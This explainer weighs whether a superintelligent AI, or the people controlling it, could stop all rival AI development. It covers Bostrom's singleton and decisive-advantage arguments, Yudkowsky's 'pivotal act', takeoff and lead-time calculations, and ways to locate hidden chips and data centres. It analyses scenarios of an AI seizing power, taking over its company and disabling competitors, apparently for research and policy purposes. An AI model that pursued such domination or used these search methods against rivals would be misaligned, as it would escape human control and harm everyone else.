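# Could one AI system stop all rival AI development worldwide?

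## The claim and what it would require

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Since the early 2000s, writers on AI strategy have argued that the first superintelligence, or the people controlling it, could prevent anyone else from building another and so become the sole power in the world. The argument usually starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and that the cycle could continue until human designers fell far behind. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first essay in a series on how one actor might come to dominate the world, traces this thinking from Good to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and finds the same assumption behind much current AI policy.

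Most of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom. His short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a philosophy journal in 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

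A singleton need not be an AI or hostile. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another. Below the top level, independent agents may pursue their own ends, as citizens do in a liberal democracy. A machine in this role might enforce only a few background conditions, so quietly that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. But several of the routes he describes are gradual and peaceful, so his forecast gives little support to the idea that the first superintelligence will suppress its rivals.

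The note presents that idea as one route among several. Bostrom writes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that assembles materials atom by atom) could use its superiority to "prevent other agencies from catching up", especially in technologies essential to its security. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he called the necessary lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". The leader could then turn that advantage into a monopoly and "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects", a line from the same chapter quoted in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation that disputes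 the argument. Bostrom argues separately that an AI would use such an advantage where a human organisation might hold back.

What the claim requires depends on how strictly one defines "domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* prefers a stricter test, which requires the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The leader would fail if there were even one hidden laboratory or missile submarine it could not counter. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such an advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An actor able to wreck the world's computing industry would still not dominate if others could rebuild it or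 strike back.

Yudkowsky considers the same possibility out of concern for safety. He expects that an AI with goals its makers failed to control would kill everyone, so the next project worries him as much as the first. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across the board), he argues that the first people to hold a controllable and sufficiently powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", a single very large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning, or melting, every GPU (graphics processing unit) on Earth, the kind of chip on which most developers train AI. He says that he does not advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would take. He also denies that there is any weak pivotal act, one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry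 out. He argues that if people could stop all dangerous projects by ordinary means, they would not need to wait for AI, so the AI must be able to do things its makers cannot, which makes it dangerous in itself.

### How developers build frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers train it by starting with a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, running vast quantities of data through it, and shifting the values a little at a time until the outputs improve. Training requires chips, data centres and researchers, and it produces a set of adjusted values called weights. A suppressor (the AI, or the group controlling it, that tries to stop all rival AI development) could target any of these.

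Chips do the arithmetic. Developers measure computing power, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on decimal numbers. They often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips with the same computing power. A rough estimate of the compute in a training run is

C = N × R × u × T

where N is the number of chips, R the peak operations per second of each chip, u the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and T the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, would deliver about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak. Few factories can make such chips, which makes manufacture an obvious place to intervene. The formula also gives a limit to what intervention achieves, because a project that loses half its chips can in principle reach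 the same total by running for twice as long. And a halt to manufacture leaves every existing chip where it is.

A large training run needs thousands of chips in constant communication, housed in data centres with ample electricity and cooling. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a third-party digest of a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives his view that electricity would limit data centre growth more than investment would. A large data centre cannot move and is hard to hide. Someone could stop the work there by cutting off the power, damaging the building or ordering the operator to close it, although a developer with capacity at several sites might only be delayed.

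Training produces a file containing the final values of the model's adjustable numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. A suppressor that destroyed every copy would undo the most expensive part of a project, but files are easy to copy. According to the summary, Aschenbrenner warned that American safety efforts would be mostly irrelevant if other actors stole the weights of an AGI, and theft would undermine a suppressor's plans in the same way. Some developers also publish their weights, and nobody can recall these open-weight models once people around the world have downloaded them.

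Researchers supply the methods. Their discoveries raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so the same result needs fewer chips over time. A suppressor could hire researchers away, forbid their work or intimidate them. *We should think about the pivotal act again* points out that Yudkowsky's example leaves this gap, since people who have lost their GPUs can build new ones. Pressure on researchers may become less effective over time, because a rival could continue with few human experts if AI systems come to do most AI research.

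### The chain of conditions

A project that loses one of these inputs stops until it finds a replacement. Stopping every project, everywhere and for good, is a much larger undertaking. For the claim to hold, five things must be true together:

1. The suppressor has a sufficient lead in the abilities that matter for stopping others.
2. It finds every rival project, that is, every effort that could produce an AI able to threaten its position.
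3. It stops each one, whether by force, threat, purchase, persuasion or law.
4. It survives retaliation from the owners of those projects and from the states that protect them.
5. It keeps the ban in force against new attempts.

Published versions of the claim tend to focus on some of these requirements and cover others only briefly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the argument as its supporters make it, with a state or other human-led actor as the suppressor. In this argument, automated AI research turns a small lead into an insurmountable one, the leader uses that lead to develop new weapons and defences, and it then uses or threatens force to stop all other AI programmes. The argument does not include finding those programmes as a separate step. Wu objects that the leader may not know about competitors who work in secret.

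The means of stopping rivals are also unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a nation racing to superintelligence, lists as open research questions whether cyberattacks would be enough and whether persuasion and propaganda could win the advantage without any attack. On retaliation, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war by China. He also seemed to assume that it could then either intimidate Beijing or disarm and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. A hostile response could therefore come before the first condition holds, while the would-be suppressor has a promising project but only ordinary power.

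Since the claim needs all five conditions, its probability is a product, in which each factor is the chance of one condition given the ones before it:

P(claim) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

If each condition had, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of being met and all were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be about 33 per cent. But the conditions are not independent. A suppressor with an enormous lead would probably also be better at searching, attacking and defending itself, so success at the first step raises the odds at every later one.

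A suppressor with a larger lead also has fewer projects to stop, because a project counts as a rival only if it could threaten the suppressor. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, a participant named Sebastian Hagen argued that a dominant AI with enough of a head start in hardware would not have to stop a hostile AI before its release, because it could safely contain the hostile AI afterwards. If he is right, a very strong suppressor could miss a few laboratories and still keep its position.

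A suppressor might not wait until it was that strong. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an actor willing to use such an advantage has a strong incentive to take the first workable opportunity, because competitors may catch up if it waits. It would then act with a barely sufficient lead, while many projects could still threaten it. The choice of method also links the later conditions. Open force may stop a laboratory quickly but invites retaliation, while a quieter approach lowers that risk but leaves more time for new projects to start.

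### Delay, staying ahead and prevention

Discussions of the claim often run together three different goals, and the five conditions bear on them unequally.

A suppressor may want only to delay its rivals, in which case it does not have to find every project or do permanent damage. Burning all the world's GPUs once would, by itself, only cause a delay. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky distinguishes delay from a permanent stop. He guesses that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He argues that restraint by the powerful actors would only postpone that moment unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He gives no data for the two years or the five actors, but the point about hardware and software does not depend on them. If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, the chips that survive become more useful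 every year.

Staying ahead of rivals is a different aim from stopping them. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability, together with a plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than one's own while continuing to advance. Under this definition, rivals can keep building AI, even very capable AI, as long as it stays weaker. Bostrom's phrase about keeping others from catching up also fits this aim. The suppressor must track its rivals' capabilities, and a lead alone may not make it safe, because a weaker AI or a weaker state with nuclear weapons can still do terrible damage.

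Prevention means that no rival AI comes into existence. It is the strictest goal, because missing a single project is a failure, and the search has to continue for as long as anyone has the knowledge and the chips to try again. A singleton does not strictly need prevention. Bostrom's first power covers threats to the top agency, so a secure singleton could allow any number of AI systems that posed no threat to it.

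Evidence that an actor can achieve one of these goals therefore does not show that it can achieve the next. An operation that sets a laboratory back by a year shows that delay is possible, but it gives little reason to think the same actor could stay ahead for decades, and even less to think it could keep every other laboratory from succeeding.

### An AI acting for itself, or people using one

The suppressor could be an AI that pursues its own goals, or a government or company whose AI does what its operators want. Amadori and colleagues assign these possibilities to separate schools of thought. In the "dominance doctrine", the operators of a superintelligence stay in control of it and win power over other people. In the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of the system. Much of the literature on decisive advantage belongs to the first school. Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must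 Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 series, discusses the contest between the United States and China and predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

The distinction changes how hard each condition is to meet. A state already has territory, police, armed forces and the power to make treaties, but it also has cities that an enemy can destroy and leaders who may refuse to act. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recalls that in the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, several American hawks urged a preventive war and President Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. The essay argues that, for the same reason, a capability may be decisive for one actor and useless to another. A pathogen that killed 99 per cent of humanity might suit a terrorist group but would be no option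 for a democracy. The essay also describes a peaceful version, in which an enforceable treaty creates a joint international AI project with strong punishments for countries that defect, and the project's leaders hold the advantage collectively.

A company is in a weaker position than a state. It may own the best models and many chips, but it answers to a government that can seize both, so it would have to keep any means of coercion secret until it used them. An AI acting for itself would start with even less. It would have no legal property or army and would run on hardware that other people own and can switch off, but it would also have no population for an enemy to threaten.

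Even if a state wins, a much smaller group may hold the monopoly. Aschenbrenner wanted an American monopoly on superintelligence as protection against lasting totalitarian rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that such a monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

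## How large a lead is needed and how long leads last

Whether an AI system is far enough ahead to stop its rivals depends on how many months ahead of the next project it is and how much stronger it becomes in that time. Bostrom describes this relationship in *Superintelligence*, in the chapter *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion* and the one after it. He calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it at once, possibly without any of them ever gaining an overwhelming lead. If it happens at a moderate speed, either outcome is possible.

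To judge how far apart projects tend to be, Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union developed six technologies that both considered strategically important. The slower country trailed by about 49 months with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But all six technologies needed new physical infrastructure, and Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer match for AI. His example is public-key cryptography. Academics published two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

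Better surveillance might shorten such gaps, but Bostrom doubts it would remove them, because a rival that has backed a worse approach may need many months to switch even if it watches the leader closely. In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant replied that a government with access to the leader's code could run it. Another answered that the code might suit only the leader's hardware, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win.

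### Lead time and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom writes the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" (the effort and skill that go into improving the system) and R is its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Optimization power comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and the system itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than the staff and the rest of the world combined. After crossover, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

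If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, the equation gives exponential growth. A leader that is L months ahead of a follower on the same curve, with capability doubling every d months, is then stronger by a factor of

2^(L/d)

A four-month lead makes the leader 16 times as capable if capability doubles every month, but only about 26 per cent more capable if it doubles every year.

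Growth could also be faster than exponential. In a second illustration, Bostrom supposes that capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover and that the system becomes easier to improve as it grows. The next doubling after the crossover then takes 7.5 months, and capability rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months. If a second project follows the same curve four months behind, the leader is about 17 per cent ahead when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader's capability has grown a thousandfold, the follower has reached only about six times the crossover level. Bostrom notes that the curve would no longer hold as the system approached physical limits.

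Bostrom therefore argues that a lead can be decisive even when two takeoffs overlap. In his example, a takeoff takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months early, it finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader could use those three months to disable the competition.

He also gives reasons why a large lead might last. Imitation usually helps followers, but a follower very far behind any leader, human or machine, may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the equipment to apply them. A leader that was itself an AI would also have no unhappy employees for competitors to hire or bribe, whereas a company whose staff still run the research can lose its secrets that way.

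### A tenfold speed-up, worked through

Suppose two developers are four months apart and the leader builds an AI that makes its research ten times faster. Over the next four months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. The follower makes four months' worth, which brings it to the point where the leader's speed-up began. The leader is now 40 months ahead measured at the old pace, but still four months ahead by the calendar.

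Once the follower has the same speed-up, both projects advance at the same rate and the gap stays at 40 months. The gap closes if the acceleration reaches a limit, for instance because the easier discoveries run out or experiments need more chips than factories can supply. The table below measures progress in months of research at the old pace, starting when the leader speeds up. It assumes that each project can gain 60 months of progress at the higher speed and then returns to the old pace.

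| Calendar month | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 62 | 40 | 22 |
| 10 | 64 | 60 | 4 |

The gap exceeds three years' worth of research for just under three months. By month 10, the lead is back to its original four months. If a lower ceiling limited the fast phase to 20 months' worth of progress, the gap would peak at 22 months. A suppressor in this position would have to find and stop its rivals while the gap was wide, or use what it had learned to raise the ceiling.

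### Small projects in a large economy

The example assumes that the leader keeps the speed-up to itself for four months. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned that assumption in a guest section for Grace's reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. It will normally sell or lease its technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. He expected that even in wartime, coalitions would share technology until at most a handful of factions remained.

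Anyone who expects AI to give one project a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why AI is unusual. Christiano thought the main candidate explanation was an abrupt jump in productivity. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. In the discussion below his post, he added that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A larger budget reduces the increase needed, so a project spending 100 billion dollars would need only a 100-fold increase to match a billion-dollar project with a 10,000-fold increase.

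Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce everyone, because it could aim only for superiority over the world's armies, or it could steal. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also takes personnel and equipment. He thought a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. However, he allowed that if AI research ability suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He considered this unlikely, and thought clearer communication and better decisions could make it even less likely.

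The participants also argued about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Sceptics said the Spaniards had help from disease and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, responded that an AI could recruit allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans. If so, comparing the AI's own resources with the world's would understate its power, although it would also depend on allies who might turn against it.

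The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any one discovery would produce a jump in AI capability. Grace quotes him on his nine years in AI research: "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". In his experience, getting many details right mattered more than the overall design. On this view, AI improves through many modest contributions from many developers. Hanson's experience ended about twenty years before the 2014 discussion, so it is weak evidence about modern methods. His argument would also be weaker if one project's AI could work through those details much faster than everyone else.

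### Whether gradual progress can still produce a winner

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates and then corrects an argument about decisive strategic advantage (DSA) that Kokotajlo first made in 2019. He assumed a "soft" takeoff, resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in the faster takeoff. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so a project might have one when the takeoff began and keep it for the few years required.

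He also argued that no country had done this in the industrial era because spies and emigrants had a whole economy to copy from and decades to do it, whereas an AI company would need to guard its ideas for only a few years.

Kokotajlo later found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's stock of extra ideas grows, but the follower stays the same number of months behind. If most new ideas are public, they speed everyone up. The leader's stock of private ideas then grows only slightly, but a rival needs far less time to match it.

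In the worked example, only the leader sped up, so its four-month lead grew to the equivalent of 40 months of progress at the old pace. If both developers had become ten times faster at the same moment, the follower could have covered the original gap in about 12 days. The lead therefore depends heavily on how much of the acceleration the leader can keep private. Kokotajlo concluded that for a project responsible for only a small share of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

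Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible. He thought that doing about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to gain one. He reports that Christiano agreed a major nation could pull ahead and win a war easily, and disagreed mainly about companies. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of its government through lobbying and activism backed by advanced technology, rather than by fighting it. This would usually happen after AIs that the company built or bought had already taken over the company.

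In *Against racing to AGI*, which is mainly about states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether being first to reach a particular level of AI would matter so much. They write that progress may be continuous, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine one capability level at which AI defeats anything weaker, even AI from the level just below. If progress is continuous, an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. No single step would then be decisive, and the leader would have to take many steps before its rivals responded.

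Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why establishing a large enough lead might be difficult. Military strength depends partly on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast a leader could manufacture them. If adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, catching up takes fewer resources than advancing the frontier, and a follower can also train its model on the outputs of the leader's model. States may steal the model or sabotage the leader once they see its lead growing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that better algorithms could instead widen the lead, with each system finding more efficient methods for training the next. They leave open whether anyone could establish a large enough lead.

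Aschenbrenner is more confident. In *Situational Awareness* he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He stresses that the coalition's technology was better but not unimaginably so. The comparison shows what a technological lead can do once an army has turned it into equipment and training, but not how quickly a leader in AI could do the same.

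### How long leads last in practice

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held first place for about a year. The second-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year ...* reports that first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and Epoch's analysis of July 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

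The leading model can be only slightly ahead. When Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in 2026, ProPakistani reported their Epoch AI scores as 161 and 160. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead corresponds to less than four weeks of progress. Epoch's error margins are also too wide to show whether some new leaders were ahead of the models they replaced.

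These figures measure how long a model stays ahead, and they probably understate how long its developer does. A company can replace its own leading model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when o3-pro followed o3 on Epoch's list of record scores. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that kept its best system for its own research could have a longer lead than the index shows. Kokotajlo's original argument relied on this kind of secrecy.

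The gap between countries is wider. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026. All these gaps fall within the range Bostrom found for the Cold War technologies.

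If progress ran at ten times the old pace, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of progress at the old pace, and a seven-month lead nearly six years. If Kokotajlo is right that a decisive advantage takes about 30 years of industrial-era progress, a project seven months ahead would need to progress about 50 times faster than the industrial era did, and one seven weeks ahead more than 200 times faster. In both cases the project would have to keep the speed-up private for its whole lead. GPT-4 had a longer lead than either of these, but rivals still caught up because OpenAI's research did not accelerate enough that year to prevent it.

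### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

These calculations depend on AI systems making AI research much faster. Progress has sped up at least once. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, show a similar acceleration, of 40 per cent, in October 2024. Epoch notes that the April change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a stronger focus on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

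A single step up like this could come from a new training method without AI systems having done much of the research. If AI were strongly accelerating its own development, we would expect the rate to keep climbing. Epoch AI finds instead that the frontier has advanced at a steady rate since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This evidence is indirect because the index does not measure research effort. Progress could stay steady even as AI contributed more to research, if new advances were also becoming harder to find. The trend also does not cover systems that developers have not released.

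Measurements of the research process itself show more change. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI found that code contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. They read this as a sign that AI is helping. But writing code is only one part of AI research, and a fourfold rise in the share of such days does not mean that capability improves four times as fast. The figures are consistent with AI making people more productive while people still supply much of the effort, which would mean the field has not reached Bostrom's crossover.

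### The American nuclear monopoly

A large lead does not guarantee that its owner will use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom suggests that it may then have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to gain one. One way it could have made its monopoly permanent, he writes, was to build up its arsenal and threaten to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike.

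The gentler option was the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its nuclear monopoly and a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none could block action against its own violations. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he rejected the plan.

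Bostrom lists what might hold back a human organisation in such a position and argues that each restraint could be weaker for an AI:

- **Appetite for risk.** A state would not normally gamble all its territory on a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. An AI might, if it valued each additional resource as much as the last.
- **Rules and roles.** People often refuse certain acts whatever the benefit, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. An AI need not.
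- **Uncertainty.** Leaders hesitate before irreversible acts without precedent. A superintelligence might see more clearly how things would turn out.
- **Mistrust among allies.** If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest, 35 of those 60 could then turn on the other 25. A single unified AI would not have this problem.
- **Cost.** Nuclear conquest would have had a terrible human and moral price. A leader that could disarm every other country without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm, would pay much less.

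Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* makes a similar case about states. It says the logic of attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb was sound, even though only "psychos" would have acted on it. It adds that superintelligence might allow a bloodless regime change instead. A government that refused to bomb its rival might accept that option.

The historical analogy is open to dispute because the American nuclear monopoly may not have been decisive. In Grace's reading group, one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He argued that losing a few cities would not have crippled it, even if American bombers had got past its air defences, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Another doubted that the United States could have kept its dominance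 after winning it. If they are right, we can infer little from American restraint about how a leader with a decisive advantage would behave, and the episode instead shows that a four-year nuclear monopoly was not enough to provide one.

Grace also observed that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group within it would have struggled to dominate in the same way. An AI project starts out much smaller. She questioned Bostrom's claim about unity as well, because the many copies of a very capable AI might work for different owners across society, as usually happens with new technologies, and then they would not act together.

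The other restraints Bostrom describes depend on what the AI wants and how far ahead it is. He says that an AI need not share human caution, but one still could. A near-bloodless victory, which would avoid most of the losses, requires what he calls almost magical technological superiority. An AI only a few months ahead, without a large speed-up that its rivals lack, would face losses and uncertainties much closer to those that American leaders faced in the 1940s.

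## Finding every rival project

A suppressor with a large enough lead would still need to know where its rivals are. Most published work on this problem concerns how governments that had agreed by treaty to limit AI could find chips that one of them had failed to declare. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing such treaties and divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. Two of the proposals include no measures for finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this task will probably be the first to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

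### Sales and ownership records

The widest search uses company accounts to trace AI chips. According to its *FAQ* on chip ownership, Epoch AI estimates sales mainly from chip sellers' reported revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Citing the resulting dataset, *AI Chip Owners*, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million (78 per cent) have a known corporate owner. Of the rest, Chinese customers bought 1.12 million, and smaller companies or unknown owners hold 3.36 million.

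These figures probably count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which matches the total almost exactly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power, which is also consistent with these figures. Google's TPUv7 chip does the work of about 2.3 H100s, so anyone searching for a million missing H100-equivalents might be looking for as few as 435,000 chips.

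The total is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leaves out smaller ones. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider consumer graphics cards, which might also be able to train a dangerous model.

A suppressor that knew who owned a chip would still not know where it was or what it was being used for. Epoch AI does not record which country chips are in, and it counts rented chips under the cloud company, not the developer using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that these two companies and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Even after locating every data centre, a suppressor would have to work out which chips were training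 a rival AI or shut down a great deal of ordinary computing as well.

The records would be most useful to the United States government. Five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. The US government could try to compel those companies to say what they run and for whom. A foreign government, or an AI acting for itself, would have to buy or steal the same information.

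### Satellite and aerial images

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now puts the figure at 45 per cent of deployed AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. A determined searcher could probably find more, because Epoch's researchers rely mostly on public sources, concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and have covered the United States much better than other countries. They also think many sites below 100 megawatts (MW) are missing from their list.

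The researchers usually begin with a news story, a company announcement or an existing database, and use images to confirm it. The New York Times, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched images of the county from above, found some likely buildings and compared them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

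These features disappear as sites get smaller. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect a facility above 10 MW, which they put at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which would look odd on such a small building. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

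The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. Recognising a data centre in a chosen image is also easier than searching a continent for one. A classifier that examined ten million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 10,000 false leads.

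The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more pessimistic. It warns that even data centres of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too generic to identify unless the analyst already knows where they are. According to Epoch AI, for example, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are "still mostly detectable" is therefore more plausible for several methods used together than for satellites alone.

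Price is another obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists reports that commercial satellite images cost from about 15 dollars to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing all the land on Earth once would cost over 2 billion dollars. A searcher could start with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which show cleared land and new buildings, and buy sharper images only of sites that looked promising. This works best during construction, when exposed foundations may show where the racks of computers will go. Once the roof is on, little changes between images.

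Aircraft and drones capture more detail. In Memphis, photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, where the company had permits for 15. The photographers could fly there freely, but a government can close the airspace over a secret site.

### Electricity, heat and sound

A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office or a shop, so a utility's records may reveal one that looks ordinary from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100, including the equipment around it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows about 1.5 kilowatts. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s draw 130 megawatts and 10,000 draw 13 megawatts. One million unlocated H100s would fill 100 sites of 13 megawatts each.

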